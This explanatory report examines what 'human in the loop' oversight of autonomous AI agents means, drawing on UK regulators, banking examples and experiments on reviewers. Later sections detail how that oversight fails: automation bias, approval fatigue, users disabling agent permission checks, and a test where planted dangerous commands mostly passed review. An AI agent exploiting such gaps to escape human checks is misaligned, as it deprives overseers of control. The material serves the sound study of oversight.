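# Meaningful human oversight of autonomous AI: what "human in the loop" can mean across sectors

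## What does "human in the loop" mean, and why is its definition in dispute?

A human in the loop is a person who must review or approve an AI system's output or action before it takes effect. Banks, hospitals, employers and public bodies use the arrangement to catch a machine's mistakes, and many laws and company policies require some version of it. But people also use the phrase for other arrangements, including some in which nobody looks at a decision until long after the software has acted on it. This ambiguity did little harm while most AI systems only produced a score or a draft for a person to use, but it causes more trouble now that companies hand whole tasks to software. In February 2026 an industry forum run by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) discussed how to interpret the term for such systems and whether different industries need a shared definition.

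### One refund, handled three ways

Suppose a customer writes to an online shop that her £40 kettle arrived cracked, and asks for a refund. The shop has software that reads such messages and looks up the order. In *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law in the UK, lists refunds among the jobs that a business might give to AI.

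With a **human in the loop**, the software drafts a decision, such as a £40 refund for an item damaged in transit, and stops. A clerk reads the customer's message and the draft, then approves, changes or rejects the draft before any money is paid.

With a **human on the loop**, the software pays the refund by itself. A supervisor watches the refunds, perhaps on a screen that shows totals and unusual cases, and can pause the software or take over a case. The customer may well receive her £40 before anyone at the shop knows she asked for it.

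A **human in command** decides whether software should handle refunds at all, for which goods, up to what sum, and when to withdraw it. This person has authority over the business but may never see an individual refund.

All three terms appear in the European Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI. A summary by the law firm Kramer Levin, *European Commission issues ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, presents them as different degrees of oversight. According to another firm's summary, Freshfields' *Building trustworthy AI*, the choice among them depends on the system's purpose and risks. A shop issuing refunds and a hospital dosing patients could therefore both follow the guidelines but oversee their systems quite differently. The guidelines also describe human in the loop as a "capability" for a person to intervene in each decision. This is weaker than requiring approval,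 because a clerk who can intervene in every refund may never do so.

Real systems mix the arrangements. The Bank of England's survey of firms, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), used the term "semi-autonomous" for systems that make a range of decisions on their own but are designed to involve a person in critical or ambiguous ones. Firms reported some degree of automated decision-making in 55% of their AI uses, and classed 24% of those as semi-autonomous. The shop could work the same way, with the software paying any claim under £50 and passing the rest to a clerk. There would then be a human in the loop for a £300 coffee machine but not for the kettle. Since the shop could truthfully say that its software does or doesn't have a human in the loop, there is good reason to ask about a particular decision rather than the whole system.

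### Approving, supervising and answering for the result

Much of the confusion arises because people use "human in the loop" for three different jobs. The first is approving a single action, as when a shop clerk approves or rejects a refund for a kettle. The second is supervising a running system, which means watching how it behaves over many cases and correcting it when it goes wrong. The third is answering for the result, which falls to whoever must put things right, or face the regulator, when the shop has wrongly refused a refund.

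Different people can hold these jobs, and a company can fill one while leaving another vacant. A clerk who approves hundreds of refunds a day is not usually responsible for the shop's compliance with consumer law, and the director who is responsible may never have read a customer complaint.

The CMA's advice on refunds helps show whether someone means supervision or case-by-case approval. Downes, in *I'm a consumer rights expert, here's what you should know*, an article for the consumer organisation Which?, reports the CMA's suggestion that someone with appropriate experience should regularly review the agent's exchanges with customers. Mondaq's *Agentic AI And Consumer Law* says the review is meant to ensure that decisions properly reflect the nature of the refund requests. This is supervision, because a shop could follow the advice fully and still let its software pay every refund without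 asking anyone. Yet Downes also describes the general idea as having a person "actively checking" that the agent makes correct decisions as part of the process, which a reader could easily take to mean case-by-case approval.

The CMA tells businesses, on the page introducing its guidance, that if an AI agent they use does something illegal, "you are responsible". It can fine a business up to 10% of its annual global turnover, according to Mondaq. The business is responsible whether or not anyone looked at the refund in question, so someone can be accountable for a decision that no human reviewed.

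People in the industry are often much vaguer than this. In Technology Record's *Agentic AI marks new operational phase for financial services*, a speaker named Bullers sums up the Bank of England's approach to AI as "there's a human somewhere in the loop". By that description, the human could be a clerk, a supervisor or a director.

### Agents, and the companies that make and use them

Agentic AI has made it urgent to define these terms. Such systems pursue a goal by planning and carrying out a series of actions using tools, with little human input at each step. Cripps' *Agentic AI and consumers CMA guidance* (2026) explains that the CMA uses the term "agentic AI" for systems that go beyond assisting human decisions. In Mondaq's account, an agent takes a goal, breaks it into smaller tasks, plans their order, fetches live data, carries out actions such as payments, and may store a memory of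 past exchanges to improve later ones.

Such an agent, given the goal of settling the kettle complaint, might look up the order, ask the customer for a photograph, compare her account with the courier's record, conclude that the claim is genuine, send a returns label, pay the £40 and correct the stock count. A human in the loop approves "an action", but the agent has taken seven. If the clerk approves only the payment, she relies on five earlier steps that she probably did not watch. If she approves all seven, the shop has spent a lot on an agent that adds to her work. An older program that only drafted a reply did not raise this problem, because the clerk did everything after the draft herself.

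The shop probably did not build the agent either. The company that develops an AI system and supplies it to others is the provider, and the organisation that uses it in its own work is the deployer. Mondaq reports that the UK's CMA considers a business responsible for its AI agent's actions in the same way as for an employee's, even if a third party designed or provides the agent. In October 2026 the CMA, the FCA, the Information Commissioner's Office (the data protection regulator) and Ofcom (the communications regulator) took the same position in a joint statement about personal agents, which shop or deal with businesses on a user's behalf. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), the regulators said that an agent's autonomy does not reduce the deployer's responsibility.

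The deployer is therefore responsible for the system, but the provider has much of the knowledge about it. In a Bank of England and FCA survey published that same month, third-party systems made up 39% of the AI systems that firms reported and 53% of those they rated highly material to their business. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that 77% of respondents relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had built themselves, compared with 24% for third-party systems. For third-party systems, most relied instead on the vendor's assurances and the contract.

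The clerk works for one company, but another may supply her screen, the explanation on it and the approve button. A provider that sells one refund agent to shops, insurers and banks has to decide whether the agent should stop before every payment or only show a supervisor what it has done. That decision depends on what each customer, and each customer's regulator, means by a human in the loop.

### The February 2026 discussion

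The Artificial Intelligence Consortium is the forum that took up the question. The Bank of England and the FCA launched it on 2 May 2025 to build on an earlier AI Public-Private Forum, and they use it to hear from people who work with AI in finance. The Bank is the UK's central bank and oversees the stability of the financial system, while the FCA regulates how financial firms treat customers and behave in markets. Under the Bank's terms of reference, the consortium meets quarterly and was to start with around 30 members. Candidates apply in writing, a secretariat from the two regulators scores the applications, and members serve unpaid.

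The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium List of participants* names 26 members besides the two chairs. Banks supply the largest group, including HSBC, Lloyds, Santander, JP Morgan and Goldman Sachs. Others come from insurers, Mastercard, universities, the trade body techUK and Holistic AI, and two come from very large technology suppliers, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Nobody on the list comes from a consumer organisation or a hospital. The group is well informed about how financial firms buy and run AI, but poorly placed to settle what a term like "human in the loop" should mean in medicine.

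Members do much of their work in small groups called workshops. One of the four covers explainability and transparency in generative AI, meaning how far people can understand what a system does and why it produced a given result. Some members there explored how to interpret "human in the loop" as systems become more autonomous, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for the online meeting of 9 February. Members said the arrangement could become "increasingly strained" as agentic AI spreads among firms and its use shifts from the back office to market-facing work. In back-office use, staff handle the output inside the organisation before it affects any customer or market, whereas a market-facing system, such as the refund agent, deals with customers, counterparties or markets directly.

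Someone not named in the minutes then asked the workshop members how important consistent definitions are when AI is used across several sectors. The questioner added that a single approach may not be appropriate, because different sectors may need different forms of explainability. One member, however, urged caution about sector-specific definitions, because providers that deliver tools and services across sectors need clarity.

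Both considerations are reasonable. A clerk can judge a cracked kettle from a photograph and an order number, but someone reviewing a refused mortgage needs to know which facts counted against the applicant, and a doctor reviewing a scan needs something else. A definition that covers all of them could be so general that it tells none of them what to do. With separate definitions, however, the provider might find that the same approve button counts as human oversight for one customer but not for another. The minutes record no resolution and no proposed wording.

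The workshop had already had a similar argument about its own central term. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2025) record that in October 2025 the workshop acknowledged that people often used "explainability", "interpretability" and "transparency" interchangeably, and that the lack of consistent definitions could impede effective risk management. Some members replied that the industry should worry less about definitions and more about building explainable models. One could similarly argue that building systems a person can actually check matters more than settling the definition of "human in the loop".

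Later in the February meeting, the whole consortium also debated whether a human in the loop is sufficient at all as systems grow more complex. One member thought that errors may become hard to detect as AI adoption increases, in both number and type, and that firms may need to monitor individual components of a system in real time as well as its outputs. This concern applies however "human in the loop" is defined. Members returned to the issue in June 2026 and observed that firms rely widely on the safeguard, although it may not be practical in all contexts.

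### How much weight the remarks can bear

The consortium's discussions are not policy. Members speak in a personal capacity, the consortium cannot make decisions, and the two regulators do not have to act on what they hear. The Bank of England also warns readers at the top of the minutes not to take the discussions as an indication of future policy.

The meeting took place under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. This anonymity matters most for the warning about sector-specific definitions, because a single member gave it and based it on the needs of providers. Microsoft and Amazon Web Services both had people at the meeting. A speaker from either company would have first-hand knowledge but also a commercial interest, since one definition is cheaper to build for than five. A banker or an academic would be more disinterested but might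 know less about the problem. Outsiders cannot tell who spoke, so they can judge the warning only by its reasoning. That reasoning is decent, but it would be a mistake to cite the warning as the consortium's position.

The same concern about strain came up when the Bank of England held three roundtables in late 2025, with smaller and UK-focused banks, with the largest international banks and with insurers. The Bank's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) records the view that the rise of agentic AI challenges the concept of a human in the loop, and several participants wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and guardrails around outcomes. The participants came from the same industry, though, and firms that hope to automate more have a reason to find human approval impractical. Their agreement shows that the worry is common, but not whether review has begun to fail.

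Some evidence also suggests that the strain in UK finance is mostly still to come. Of the 105 firms that completed the full 2026 survey, 80% had deployed AI agents, Legal 500 reports, but mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. Only 2% reported agents with broad autonomy. Even counting planned deployments, fewer than 10% of respondents expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments, according to Lewis Silkin. The firms that answered do not represent the whole sector, and plans change. Still, most of them have so far kept a person between the agent and the customer, which fits the members' cautious wording that the arrangement "may become" strained.

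The FCA has since said it wants human oversight, escalation triggers and senior managers who are personally accountable for AI systems, as The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports. In the shop, that would mean someone who watches the refund agent, a condition that sends a case to a person, and a director who is accountable for the whole system. Industry speakers at a panel in July also called human oversight non-negotiable and agreed on the need to rethink what it means in practice, techUK (2026) reports.

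Almost everyone wants a human involved, but few have settled what purpose that person should serve. The answer depends partly on whether people who review a machine's decisions catch its errors. It also depends on law, because existing rules already require human involvement in some decisions and may differ in what they require that person to be able to do. A further question is what could replace approval before every action if that proves unworkable for some systems.

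## Why does human review strain when AI faces customers and acts by itself?

An AI system's work is fairly easy to check when it is a draft letter on an employee's screen, but checking becomes harder as the system does more of the job. Sheldon Mills's review for the FCA's board, *AI and the future of retail financial services* (2026), examines how AI could change retail finance by 2030. It describes this shift through five roles that a person can have alongside an AI system, using a scale from a 2025 paper by Feng and colleagues.

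### One savings account, five roles

Suppose a customer keeps £12,000 in an account that pays 1% interest, while other banks offer 4%. Staying put costs her £360 a year.

As an *operator*, she uses AI as a tool. She asks it to explain an account's terms, then compares the alternatives, applies and moves the money herself. As a *collaborator*, she works through the choice with the software. It lists some accounts, she mentions she may need £3,000 at short notice, and it narrows the list.

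As a *consultant*, the customer lets the software lead. It plans the switch and asks for her preferences, but she still decides. (The term describes her role, although it sounds like the software's.) As an *approver*, she finds the application filled in and the transfer ready, but no money moves until she agrees.

As an *observer*, she sets the limits in advance and reviews the results later. She might let an agent move her savings whenever another bank pays at least half a percentage point more, as long as £3,000 stays accessible. The agent could then switch banks, and she would learn of it afterwards from a log.

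The approver is a human in the loop and the observer is a human on the loop, so review of each decision ends by the observer stage. It can end earlier because Mills's general definition has the approver sign off only "key steps", although the customer in one of his examples authorises "each step" of a savings switch. If the agent asks only about the final transfer, nobody reviews its decision to leave a building society off the list. A firm could therefore call its customers approvers even though they never review most of the agent's decisions.

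Employees can have the same five roles. An analyst might approve an AI-drafted report of suspicious activity, or only monitor a system that investigates by itself. According to Mills, the rules on senior managers' accountability and good customer outcomes work well while AI assists a person, but become harder to apply at the approver and observer stages.

### The arithmetic of checking everything

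Volume is the simplest reason for a firm to stop reviewing every action. If a bank's agent handled 20,000 customer requests a day and took four actions on each, the bank would have 80,000 actions to review. At two minutes per action, reviewing them all would take about 2,670 hours. The bank would need about 380 reviewers, each working seven productive hours a day.

All of these inputs are invented, and the result depends heavily on the review time:

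| Time spent on each action | Reviewer hours per day | Reviewers needed |
|---|---:|---:|
| 10 seconds | 222 | 32 |
| 30 seconds | 667 | 95 |
| 1 minute | 1,333 | 190 |
| 2 minutes | 2,667 | 381 |
| 5 minutes | 6,667 | 952 |

The bank can cut the number of reviewers almost as far as it likes by giving them less time for each action. At ten seconds an action, 32 people could review every action, and the bank could truthfully say that a person approves each one. But ten seconds is only long enough to read a name and an amount, and probably too short to open the customer's file and consider whether the payment makes sense.

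Careful review may also cancel the savings that led the bank to buy the agent. If a request involves four actions and each takes two minutes to review, the review takes eight minutes. If an employee could have handled the whole request in that time, the bank now pays for the same amount of labour plus the agent.

The bank could reduce the review work by having one reviewer look at all four actions together, reading the file only once, or by checking only the last action in each request. At two minutes per request, checking only the last action would take about 95 people, but they would have to assume the first three actions were correct.

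Some agents already work at volumes that no such department could handle. Mills reports that Alipay, a Chinese payment service, processed 120 million transactions started by agents in one week of February 2026. Reviewing each one for two minutes would take 4 million hours, or the working week of about 114,000 people.

However, the same system served 100 million users, so each user averaged little more than one transaction. A customer can approve one payment a week without much trouble. Volume is therefore a strong argument against having a firm's staff check every transaction, but a much weaker one against asking customers to approve their own. Customers might still approve payments without reading the details.

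### Speed, long chains and actions that cannot be undone

A savings transfer can usually wait for the customer to approve it on her phone, so speed alone is a poor reason to drop her approval. Speed is a more serious concern when many agents act at once. Some of the people Mills consulted worried about agents that could shift savings between banks and building societies instantly. Banks rely on deposits to fund their lending, so if deposits become easier to move, the banking market could become more fragile and loans could cost more. The FCA has estimated that about £300 billion sits in low-interest accounts, so the amount such agents could move is large.

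Suppose a bank's staff reviewed every outgoing transfer on a night when thousands of customers' agents started moving money to get a better rate elsewhere. The staff would find nothing wrong with any single transfer, because each customer is entitled to move her own money. The danger to the bank is the total, which a person checking one transfer at a time can't see. Slowing every transfer to the pace of human review might protect the bank, but the delay would cost its customers interest. This is a forecast, and it depends on many customers first becoming observers or very quick approvers.

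Even for a single customer, an error becomes more likely as the number of steps grows. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and nothing corrects its mistakes, it completes four steps without error about 96% of the time, but twenty steps only about 82% of the time. At the bank with 20,000 requests a day, nearly 800 requests would contain an error even if each took only four steps. This calculation treats errors as independent, which they often aren't. A later step may catch an earlier mistake, but a misunderstanding at the start may also spoil every step that follows.

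Mills warns that an agent with poor information about what the customer wants will "pursue the wrong objective competently". Suppose a customer mentions that she needs her £12,000 for a house deposit in March, but the agent records only that she wants the best rate. It finds the best rate on an account that locks the money away for two years, fills in the form correctly and prepares a transfer for the right amount to the right bank. If the customer checks the amount, the bank and the rate before approving the transfer, she will find them all in order. To catch the error, she would have to redo the work she gave to the agent.

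The chains are also getting longer. Mills cites research by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, on how long a task leading models can complete by themselves. By February 2026, they could complete about half of the software tasks that would take a person 12 hours. That success rate makes the figure a poor guide to what a bank could leave unchecked, but it suggests that an agent may soon do a day's worth of work before anyone has to look at it.

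According to *An eye on AI in financial services*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's global survey, *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), concludes that "traditional manual oversight" does not suit this use of AI, and that errors become harder to detect as firms automate more decisions. This is a reasonable worry about chains of automated decisions, but manual checks may still be useful at some points in them.

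The best reason to keep some of those checks is that some actions can't be undone. If the agent moves £12,000 to another of the customer's own accounts, she can move it back. But if it also closes the old account, and that account paid a rate the bank no longer offers, she can't get that rate back. Mills notes that with autonomous systems, customers may suffer a loss before they are aware of it. An observer who reads the log on Friday can stop the agent from repeating Tuesday's mistake, but can't recover what the customer lost.

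Approving actions in advance is more valuable when they can't be reversed, but volume and speed make it harder. Mills expects firms to respond by automating more of the tasks that are routine and easy to reverse, and putting stronger controls on actions that are high in value or matter to a customer's outcome. This is sensible, but a later action in a chain can make an earlier one irreversible. For example, a transfer that was safe to automate is no longer safe if the agent then closes the account the money came from.

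### Agents on both sides, with nobody in between

So far the bank has had an agent and the customer has been a person. Mills also expects some complaints to be handled between agents, with the customer's agent raising a problem and the firm's agent assessing or settling it. Suppose the customer's agent complains that the bank took three months to release her savings. The bank's agent checks its records, agrees the delay was the bank's fault and offers £25, which her agent accepts. Nobody has to wait on the phone, and for a small complaint this may well be an improvement.

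But a bank employee who reviewed the settlement would have only the bank's records, which show what its own agent did but not what the customer told her agent. If the customer's agent had orders to accept any offer above £20, the bank would not know that she had lost £90 in interest.

Customers' agents can also increase the number of cases that need review. Mills reports that consumers already use AI to write complaints, some of which contain irrelevant legal arguments that put extra strain on firms and on the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms. AI could make it easier to produce complaints in larger numbers. The daily limits a bank can set on its own agent don't restrict how many complaints its customers' agents send.

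The bank may not know whose agent it is dealing with. The UK has no register of those who operate AI agents, and Mills says a firm has no way to distinguish a genuine agent from an impersonator. A human reviewer could therefore read an agent's request carefully and still not know who is behind it.

Several agents can also fail together. According to the Bank of England's minutes of the February 2026 meeting, members of another workshop, on novel and high-impact uses of AI, said that speed, greater autonomy and shared dependencies can combine to cause related failures within and between firms. This can happen even where the underlying AI models differ. If agents at five banks relied on the same faulty source of interest rates, reviewers at each bank would see only their own agent's decisions, which might all look reasonable.

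The cause that is easiest to overlook is that customer-facing AI removes an employee who was reviewing its output, though nobody described her job that way. In back-office use, an adviser may ask AI to draft a pension letter and then read it before sending it. She may notice that the tone is too cheerful for a customer whose husband has just died, or that the letter recommends a product the customer told her last week he didn't want. No procedure has to list these checks, because she makes them as part of her job.

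Customer service shows what happens when that person is removed. At the operator end of Mills's scale, an employee on a live call receives suggested answers from AI and chooses what to say. At the observer end, AI resolves the whole case, and staff look at samples and complaints. The customer is then the first person to read a wrong answer, and is usually less able than the employee to recognise it.

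Debt advisers told Mills about people who had asked general-purpose AI services for help, received incorrect information, and then needed guiding back to a safer course. He adds that misinformation can keep influencing people's decisions after it is corrected, so a late correction may help less than an early one. The advisers' reports don't show how common such cases are. They also concern tools that consumers chose themselves, not services from which a financial firm had removed an employee.

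Firms can try to write down what the employee used to notice. The Paypers reports that, in one example of good practice the FCA published in October 2026, a firm kept a live list of signs that a customer may be vulnerable. Its chatbot used the list to flag people who might need a human adviser. Such a list is useful, but it can contain only signs somebody has thought of.

UK payment rules still assume that a person is present at the moment of payment, even if no employee is involved. Mills says that the payments rulebook was written with a human approver in mind, and that consent under open banking, the system through which customers share account data and start payments, requires somebody to click "approve". These rules fit a customer who approves each transfer much better than one who gave her agent general instructions months earlier. Mills also expects that a firm unsure who would pay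 for an outside agent's mistake will demand its own confirmation from a person at every step. Caution about liability may therefore keep people in the loop for longer than the technology requires.

### How far firms and customers have moved

Much of the argument so far concerns systems that few British firms run yet. The best evidence is the fourth Bank of England and FCA survey of AI use, published on 26 October 2026. Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% used AI, up from 75% in 2024, although Legal 500 cautions that the mix of firms and the questions had changed. Of the 105 firms that completed the full survey, 2%, or about two firms, reported agents with broad autonomy.

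Another 14% of firms planned to deploy agents within a year, on top of the 80% that already had agents of some kind, so almost every firm in the group will soon have some. Lewis Silkin reports that firms are willing to use agents for internal productivity, coding and communication with customers, but not for high-impact decisions. Operations and IT accounted for around 31% of all reported AI deployments. An agent that helps a programmer can make expensive mistakes, but a colleague has a good chance of finding them before any customer does.

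In the 2024 edition, firms classed 2% of their AI uses as capable of fully autonomous decisions. The news site The Stack reported this under the headline *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk*. The two editions' similar figures don't show a trend, because the earlier one is a share of all AI uses and the later one is a share of firms with a particular kind of agent. The Stack also noted that most of the models in the 2024 survey had low materiality, for instance because they affected few customers.

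There is a good case that the strain is exaggerated. Mills writes that most early deployments leave people as operators or collaborators, and that few parts of financial services will become entirely autonomous. He reports Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance figures showing that more than half of the firms surveyed worldwide were piloting or deploying agents, but adds that most deployment remains limited in scope and subject to human oversight. Some decisions also had no human reviewer before AI was introduced. Mills points out that if a lender already assessed loan applications automatically, adding AI does not change the human role. On this view, firms are already acting prudently, and the hypothetical case of 380 reviewers describes a situation that hardly any bank faces.

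This seems right as a description of 2026, but there are two reasons not to rely on it heavily. A count of firms is a poor guide to how many customers deal with agents, because ten respondents accounted for 43% of all the AI systems reported in the survey and 62% of those that firms rated highly material. A policy change at one large bank could affect more people than the unchanged policies of fifty small firms. Supervision can also mean many things, and most surveys would count an employee who approves each action in ten seconds as human oversight.

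Customers are cautious too, though perhaps less than one might expect. For Mills's review, Yonder Consulting surveyed 5,026 UK adults online in April 2026 and asked how likely they were to use three kinds of financial AI if it were available. The three kinds do not match the five roles exactly:

| What the AI would do | Would definitely or probably use it |
|---|---:|
| Review documents and accounts, then recommend | 36% |
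| Take actions, but ask permission each time | 30% |
| Act by itself on instructions or goals set in advance | 20% |

Willingness falls by ten percentage points when the AI stops asking permission, a larger drop than when it starts to act. People seem to value being asked. Still, a fifth of adults say they would let AI act without asking, as do 28% of those who already use AI.

Mills describes this fifth as "open to AI making decisions for them", which is fair if we remember that they were responding to a description. Actual use is much more modest. Among people who had done at least one personal finance task, 16% used AI to help, mainly for information or suggestions. Of all respondents, 24% said nothing would persuade them to use AI in financial services.

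The survey also gives a reason to doubt that customers can replace the missing employee. Only 40% knew that they would have no formal way to seek compensation if they followed financial advice from a general-purpose AI service. The rest either believed they had some protection or didn't know. Someone who thinks she can get her money back has less reason to check a transfer carefully before approving it.

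The sceptical case is weakest where customers use their own agents. Mills points to the American investment platforms Robinhood and Public, which let customers connect their own agents to trade according to set criteria. Robinhood also lets those agents spend by credit card. He expects more people to build agents and hand them parts of their finances. A British bank can require approval whenever its own agent moves money, but it has much less control over how closely customers watch their agents.

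## Do human reviewers catch the errors they are there to catch?

Requiring approval protects a customer only if the person approving notices when something is wrong. Researchers can test this by planting errors among an AI system's outputs and counting how many the reviewers stop. Two experiments from 2026 studied people approving an AI agent's actions. In one, reviewers stopped about 14% of the dangerous actions. In the other, reviewers using the best of four screen designs stopped about 76%. Human review can therefore be nearly useless or fairly good. Much depends on how many requests the reviewer has already seen and what information the screen shows.

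### How a reviewer comes to miss an error

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. It leads to two kinds of error, which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls commission and omission. Take the savings agent that chose a two-year account for a customer who needed her money in March, and suppose her file notes the date. A bank employee who reads the note but approves the account anyway, assuming the agent allowed for it, makes an error of commission. If he never opens the file because the agent raised no warning, he makes an error of omission.

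Reviewers also lose vigilance when errors are rare. If one refund in 500 is wrong and a clerk reviews 200 a day, she meets an error about twice a week. She could approve everything unread and be right 99.8% of the time, and she may never hear about the errors she missed. One of the 12 regular users of generative AI interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." A more reliable system makes this worse, because the reviewer gets less practice at finding errors and has less reason to look.

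A large number of requests causes approval fatigue, whether or not the system is reliable. According to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), some users of coding agents face hundreds of prompts in a session and switch on a mode that approves everything. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time. A long run of approvals may therefore reflect habit or tiredness, although a software company could easily mistake it for trust.

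These causes often occur together but need different remedies. Fewer requests should help a tired clerk but will do little for a well-rested doctor who finds a wrong diagnosis convincing.

### Doubts that are older than agents

Ben Green made the best-known case against relying on reviewers in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies ask of them. He also thought the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms. He wanted agencies to produce evidence that their form of oversight works before relying on it. Walter (2023) took a similar position in a policy brief that criticised the draft EU AI Act for ignoring the possibility that human supervisors would err.

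In 2024 Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a meta-analysis that combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, a person and an AI together did better than the person alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. These losses were concentrated in tasks where people made decisions. The combination tended to gain when the person alone was better than the AI, which suggests that reviewers contribute less as the AI comes to outperform them.

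The finding is a weaker argument against human review than it may appear. Average accuracy gives all mistakes equal weight, but a bank might accept a few needless refusals if its reviewers stopped one ruinous transfer. The experiments also predate agents that carry out long chains of actions. Later studies have tested more directly whether people notice planted errors in medicine, hiring, lending and the supervision of agents.

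### Doctors with faulty advice

Before chatbots reached the clinic, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

| Radiologists' experience | With a correct suggestion | With a wrong suggestion |
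|---|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got most of these cases wrong. The suggestions were simulated, and their 30% error rate is much higher than a hospital would knowingly accept. It isn't obvious which way this biases the result. Frequent errors might have made the radiologists more alert, in which case rarer errors would be even harder to catch.

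The final AI Act asks providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but training may not be enough to prevent it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial, run in Pakistan between June and August 2025, of 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. Those physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the group with error-free advice, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment.

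The average covers all six cases, so the drop on the three faulty ones may have been about twice as large. Consulting the chatbot was optional, but about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*. The sample was small, and the trial had no group working without AI. The trial therefore shows that wrong advice is worse than right advice, even for trained doctors, but not whether these doctors would have done better with no advice.

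The form of the advice can matter as much as its content. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, physicians followed a wrong diagnosis in 25% to 31% of cases when the model gave its standard output. When it listed several possible diagnoses, they followed its wrong first choice in 63% to 80% of cases. Perhaps the list reassured physicians that the alternatives had already been considered, though one would expect it to encourage doubt.

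Some evidence from ordinary clinical work, however, suggests that reviewers don't simply copy an AI's output. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which a chatbot prepared patients' information before they saw a specialist. If the specialists had simply copied the chatbot's assessments, their notes should have differed from those of colleagues without it. The researchers found no systematic difference, even with software trained to tell the two sets apart. The comparison doesn't show that the specialists would have caught a serious error, because it didn't test them on one.

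### Reviewers who disagree with the machine and still don't help

In hiring and lending, reviewers may fail to catch errors even though they constantly override the AI. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest experiment on this, with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Most of the researchers work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

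The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public as applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes, which stood in for a job, and played a game in which they decided how much of an investment's proceeds to return to a lender, which stood in for a loan. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI. The "fair" kind did not use gender or nationality, while the "generic" kind used both and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat.

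Each professional then made 12 choices, each between two applicants. Some worked alone and others saw grades from one of the AIs. They earned more if the person they picked did well at the sums or returned more money. The researchers also told them plainly whether relying on their AI could lead them to discriminate.

The warning had no detectable effect on how much the professionals relied on the AI, since they were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one. They didn't follow either closely. When the AI graded one applicant well above the other, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time, slightly more often than chance. But the AI still affected their choices. They slightly favoured women when choosing without AI, showed no such preference with the fair AI, and discriminated against women and against Italians with the discriminatory one.

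Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. It did not protect the applicants, because the professionals' overrides partly followed their own preferences, such as favoring people of their own nationality. Most of the professionals would have earned more by always following the AI. The EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from the findings that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

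The experiment was a harsh test because the professionals saw the same six facts about each applicant as the generic AI did, so they had no independent information to correct it with. A real recruiter can telephone a referee. In follow-up interviews, participants said their value lay in judging an applicant's particular situation, which the experiment gave them little chance to do. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. They said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, so a reviewer who notices discrimination may let it pass if she believes her employer wants it.

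A University of Washington experiment had a similar result. Participants chose three of five job candidates to interview, with AI suggestions that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. They tended to mirror the bias, according to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. These suggestions were also simulated, because researchers can rarely get real hiring data.

### People approving what an agent does

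Anthropic ran the largest test of approval prompts shortly before removing most of them from Claude Code, an agent that writes software and runs commands on a computer. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the study, in which 1,053 paid professional testers used the agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

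That decline is consistent with approval fatigue. However, each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start. They were also working in a test environment, where a disaster would not have harmed them. A programmer guarding her own company's database would probably read more carefully. Anthropic also used the result to support a change to its product. An automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands, now replaces most prompts by default. Researchers with no stake in the product need to replicate the 13.6% figure.

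In ordinary use, Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, and 62% have at some point switched off the checks or told the agent not to ask again before running shell commands, which can change almost anything on a computer. Yet they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for a whole job. Users are the experts on whether a plan matches what they want, and they see plans much less often than requests to run a command. Some rejections are surely matters of taste rather than discovered errors, but they show that the same people do read some of what they are asked to approve.

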